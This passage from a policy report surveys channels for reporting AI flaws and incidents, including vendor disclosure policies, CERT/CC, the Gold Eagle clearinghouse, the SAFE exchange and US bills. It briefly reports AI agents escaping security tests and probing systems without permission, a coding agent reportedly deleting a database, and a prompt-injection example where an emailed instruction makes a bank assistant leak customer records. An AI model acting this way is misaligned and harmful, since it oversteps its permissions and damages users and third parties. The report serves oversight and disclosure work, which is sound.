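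CERT/CC had already contacted several vendors about the 2025 jailbreaks, so Carnegie Mellon overstates slightly when it says that the AI community had lacked a formal pathway for reporting these flaws and coordinating a response. FLARE-AI's main benefit for AISIRT may be that it brings in AI researchers who would not have thought to use CERT/CC's form.

AISIRT and CERT/CC may matter more after a report arrives. FLARE-AI can send the same report to a dozen companies, but it does not negotiate a publication date with them, as the proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would. CERT/CC can negotiate one for security flaws, but it is not clear who would do so for a report about biased hiring advice.

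### Will companies accept the reports?

Better delivery of flaw reports will not help much if companies reject them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI problems specifically. The table shows how many times policies accepted or excluded some of the main types of AI problem.

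| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its public interface | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented information) | 1 | 6 |

Companies mostly accept reports about stolen data or stolen models, and are much less willing to accept ones about what a model says. This pattern is fairly clear, although the numbers are small.

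Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only "a user's own session" and may be impossible to prevent fully. The first reason makes sense when a user tricks a chatbot into swearing, but it is much weaker for weapons instructions, which mainly endanger people outside the conversation. Even if full prevention is impossible, a partial fix could be worth having, and Gleave replies that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples.

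Piao and colleagues also found that 67% of the policies that mentioned AI offered a safe harbor, compared with 18% of the others. Companies that had thought about AI reports were apparently more willing to protect the people who send them, although their policies also tended to be more complete in general.

Their data end in August 2025. A year later, Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. In October 2025, Gleave's co-author, Rich Barton-Cooper, had emailed xAI about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Gleave and Barton-Cooper suggest that some companies may avoid engaging with such reports because a written record of a known risk could help people sue them.

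Even the two companies with a reporting route can make sharing difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties, which pay researchers for finding jailbreaks that involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants must sign nondisclosure agreements, which Gleave says do not clearly allow them to tell other affected companies. The researcher whose jailbreak works on three chatbots might therefore have to choose between a reward and warning every affected company, a conflict that no reporting form can remove.

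Anthropic set different terms for a separate program covering jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. It opened the program after the US government reportedly had access to the model suspended. Anyone can submit without signing a nondisclosure agreement, tell other affected vendors, and publish once they have agreed on timing with Anthropic. But the program pays nothing and covers only cyber misuse.

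Some evaluators have written their own disclosure policies rather than wait for the companies. Transluce's August 2026 policy allows it to warn other developers about security vulnerabilities that may also affect them. Transluce generally publishes within 60 days of telling the developer. The policy counts universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, as security vulnerabilities. Transluce handles problems such as flattery or hate speech case by case, partly because they may have no quick technical fix.

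FLARE-AI cannot make a company act either. But if CERT/CC receives the same report, the company no longer controls whether anyone else hears about it, as the 2025 jailbreak note showed.

### Leaks and floods

A collection of unfixed flaws would be very useful to attackers. FLARE-AI's designers say they address this risk by not storing reports centrally and by letting reporters decide who gets them. This removes one obvious target, but a report sent to 12 organizations can still leak from any of them. The design also includes tools for recipients to search for reports and export them in bulk, which would seem to require somebody to store the reports.

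Easy reporting could also create too much work for the people who check reports. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, expects many reports to be about minor issues and thinks that such schemes need the backing of credible organizations (Knight, 2026, *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*). The people who check software vulnerabilities are already overloaded, and automation has brought them limited relief, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026).

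FLARE-AI's opening questions and standard format should make each report quicker to sort, but the details that would help most, such as how to repeat an attack and how often it works, are optional. A single submission can also create work for several organizations. Security researchers warned the designers about large numbers of nearly identical jailbreak reports and suggested software to detect them, but *FLARE-AI* does not list such software among its main changes. Large companies can probably build tools to process the reports, but small developers may struggle.

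A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026 could provide some of the official backing that Chowdhury wants. Knight reports that it would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to develop standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database of those flaws. Members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the bill. If the database included unfixed flaws, it could become the kind of target that FLARE-AI's designers tried to avoid creating.

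## What would AI information-sharing centers add?

FLARE-AI and AISIRT try to report flaws to the companies that can fix them, while an information-sharing center mainly warns the organizations that might be attacked next. In the US these centers are often called ISACs (information sharing and analysis centers), and most serve one industry. IT-ISAC, for example, serves technology companies, and Health-ISAC serves hospitals and other health organizations.

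### How a center works

Suppose a criminal emails hidden instructions to a bank's AI assistant, which then sends out customer records. The bank reports the attack in confidence to its information-sharing center. The center's staff check the report, remove details that identify the bank, and send members a warning that describes the email and how to block similar ones. Another bank can act on the warning the same day, even if the developer needs months to fix the assistant.

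CISA has a similar process for the companies and agencies in its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. Its playbook for AI incidents and vulnerabilities, summarized in a fact sheet (CISA, 2025), includes triage, analysis and enrichment (adding related information to a report). Participation is voluntary.

AISIRT would instead work with the assistant's vendor on a fix, and normally keep the details private until the fix was ready. A public database would probably record the theft only after a news story about it, but anyone could then read the entry. A center usually sends warnings only to its members, as MITRE's AI Incident Sharing does, and those warnings don't fix the product. Ideally, the bank would report to both its center and AISIRT.

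Four US plans would spread information about AI flaws or attacks more widely, although only the AI-ISAC is an information-sharing center in the usual sense.

| Plan | Sponsor | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC | Department of Homeland Security and two other federal offices | Threats to AI security | Still under discussion in February 2026 |
| Gold Eagle | Treasury, CISA and the Department of War | Software vulnerabilities, especially those AI finds | Operating since July 2026 |
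| SAFE | Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition | Security incidents and near misses involving AI agents | Draft published for comment in August 2026 |
| H.R. 9333 | Three members of the House of Representatives | AI flaws of all kinds | Bill introduced in June 2026 |

### The AI-ISAC

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC "to promote the sharing of AI-security threat information and intelligence", as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the National Cyber Director's office and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

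Six months later, CISA's Nick Andersen described only an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The center apparently has still not opened.

Some victims may not need a new center. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* responded to the plan by recommending that the existing centers share this information. A hospital that belongs to Health-ISAC would gain little from a second place to report an attack on its AI system. The case for a new center is stronger for AI developers, whose models are used across many industries. Some already share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose work was on the agenda of a May 2026 workshop, according to NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI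 Risks* (2026).

### Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse

The federal "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" is mainly for vulnerabilities in ordinary software. AI models now find these faster than many developers can fix them. A June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, required the Treasury and several security agencies to form the clearinghouse within 30 days. The clearinghouse would keep companies from needlessly scanning the same code, check the vulnerabilities they found, and help get the most important patches out first.

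The clearinghouse, now called Gold Eagle, launched on 14 July, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The White House (2026) said that the clearinghouse had already begun taking in vulnerabilities. It would suit a flaw like LeftoverLocals well, but not a jailbreak, since there may be no patch to distribute. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) advises companies to keep using existing channels, rather than Gold Eagle, to report an attack in progress.

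CERT/CC had a documented role in Gold Eagle at the start. Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute told Cybersecurity Dive in August that VINCE would take in reports, use automation and AI to rank them, and deliver them to CERT/CC for possible coordinated disclosure. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) similarly reports CISA as saying that Gold Eagle would screen out duplicates and that qualifying reports would open cases in VINCE. Neither account mentions AISIRT. Carnegie Mellon University wrote in July that FLARE-AI and its partners, including CERT/CC, were "positioned to be links" in the federal reporting chain. This describes an opportunity and does not show that anyone had assigned AISIRT a role.

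Even CERT/CC's role may have shrunk since. *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026) reports that CISA's own disclosure team took over ownership and management of the platform when CISA replaced VINCE with VINCE-NT in September. CISA also helps run the Gold Eagle clearinghouse and now manages its own cases in VINCE-NT, so Gold Eagle's reports may well go there too, though neither Poireault nor French mentions the clearinghouse.

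Outside experts doubted that the original arrangement could handle the reports. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC lacked the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. She also worried, as FLARE-AI's designers had, about keeping so many unfixed flaws in one place. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security firm Chainguard, expected most people to keep reporting to the software's developers first, but thought the government could help a lot by telling people which patches to install. Gold Eagle also has competition from two other coordination projects, Chainguard's Athena and the Linux Foundation's Akrites.

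### SAFE and its timetable

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is closer to AISIRT's subject because it concerns security failures of AI systems themselves. Nvidia, Red Hat, Cisco, Hugging Face, CrowdStrike and other members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition, wrote the draft. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened it for comment on 4 August, after AI agents had escaped controlled security tests and reached other organizations' systems.

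Members would report when an AI system gets into a third party's system without authorization or exposes confidential information. They would also report an agent that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Some near misses count too. An agent that believed it was in a simulation would get no exemption, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), which gives this timetable:

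| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organizations |
| Four business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

Members would also preserve the agent's prompts, its permissions and a log of the tools it used. Nvidia's Justin Boitano compared the software that runs an agent, and monitors everything the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder. SAFE's staff would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend controls, which could include ready-made tests and detection rules.

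SAFE would do more than a typical information-sharing center, since it would also ask for public reports and follow up on repairs. Its scope is still narrow, however, and might not cover incidents like the one on Replit, where a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's database, because the agent damaged its own user's data and did not break into anyone else's system.

The drafters used NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems as a model. US aviation regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to NASA, but SAFE has no formal safe harbor. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Members may be less willing when they have to publish accounts of their own agents breaking into customers' networks.

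### H.R. 9333

Two Democrats and a Republican introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333) on 18 June (U.S. Congress, 2026). Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in consultation with CISA, would run a voluntary program for reporting AI flaws.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The definition does not require harm or bad intent. Its wording closely resembles CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, but the bill covers much more than security policies. For example, a chatbot that invents refund terms could have a flaw under this definition.

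Under the bill, NIST would either create a national database of flaws or adapt an existing one, and could let a university or research institution maintain it. The bill does not mention Carnegie Mellon, CERT/CC or AISIRT, though the university would presumably be eligible. NIST would also have to consider when to make flaws public, so the bill leaves open how much secrecy an unfixed flaw would get.

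The bill's provisions on incidents are more tentative. NIST would ask experts how to tell security incidents from safety incidents, and whether tracking either would be worth the cost. NIST would report to Congress within three years of the bill's passage, so a national incident system would not come soon even if the bill passed quickly.

### Should governments start with security?

All four plans depend on companies volunteering information that could embarrass them. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains why many don't. An injured person must show harm to win damages, and a court can order a company to hand over any honest account it wrote of how its chatbot hurt somebody, which could help show that harm. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. The companies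 that know the most about AI failures therefore have good reason not to write them down.

Governments could collect the information instead, but powerful companies would probably resist if that helped people sue them. McGregor argues that collecting security information is politically easier because governments have long collected and shared information about software vulnerabilities, and companies broadly accept that this benefits them too. McGregor therefore advises governments to start with AI security incidents, label the data clearly as security data, and expand to other harms once they have the staff and experience.

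But security sharing also depends on legal protection. Gold Eagle relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. When the clearinghouse launched, Congress had extended that law only through September 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Hospitals have a similar concern. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* quotes the group's security chief, Errol Weiss, complaining that a new federal forum lacks the old one's liability protections.

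Companies may thus share security data partly because Congress has protected them when they do. Similar protection might get them to share records of other harms, but it could also keep evidence from people whom an AI system has injured.

Security methods also work poorly for many other harms, as McGregor acknowledges. Keeping a vulnerability secret until it is fixed makes sense when attackers could use it. If a hiring system unfairly rejects women, there is no attacker to hide the problem from, and the rejected applicants need to know soon. McGregor's separate label would stop people from mistaking security data for a record of all AI harm, but it would not get the other harms recorded.

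Those other harms are a large omission. Kumar and colleagues' registry of AI agent events includes failures that involved no attacker, and nearly all of these caused harm. A security-only system could miss every one of them. Starting with security is probably the fastest way to get a government program running, but the promised expansion to other harms could take years or never happen.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This advice has a similar limit, because it could make one company's products safer while its competitors repeat its mistakes.

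### Mandatory reporting

Laws can require some of the reports that companies would rather not make. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to alert the authorities.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act generally requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a serious incident within 15 days, or sooner after a death. The original law set August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of the rules for high-risk systems.

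Both laws cover security failures and other harms, but McGregor notes that they apply only to the most serious or safety-critical cases. He adds that nobody has yet built the infrastructure to collect, analyze and distribute such reports at scale. NIST distinguishes reporting, which is formal notice to a government body, from information sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions. A regulator could receive every report the law requires while other companies remain unaware of the problems reported.

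A second House bill, H.R. 9477, would require developers of the most capable models to report certain dangerous behaviors and security failures to the Commerce Department within seven days. Developers could face penalties of up to $2 million per violation, and their reports would be protected from public disclosure, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*. SAFE's deadline of four business days would be shorter than the standard deadline in any of these laws or bills, but a company could avoid it by not joining.
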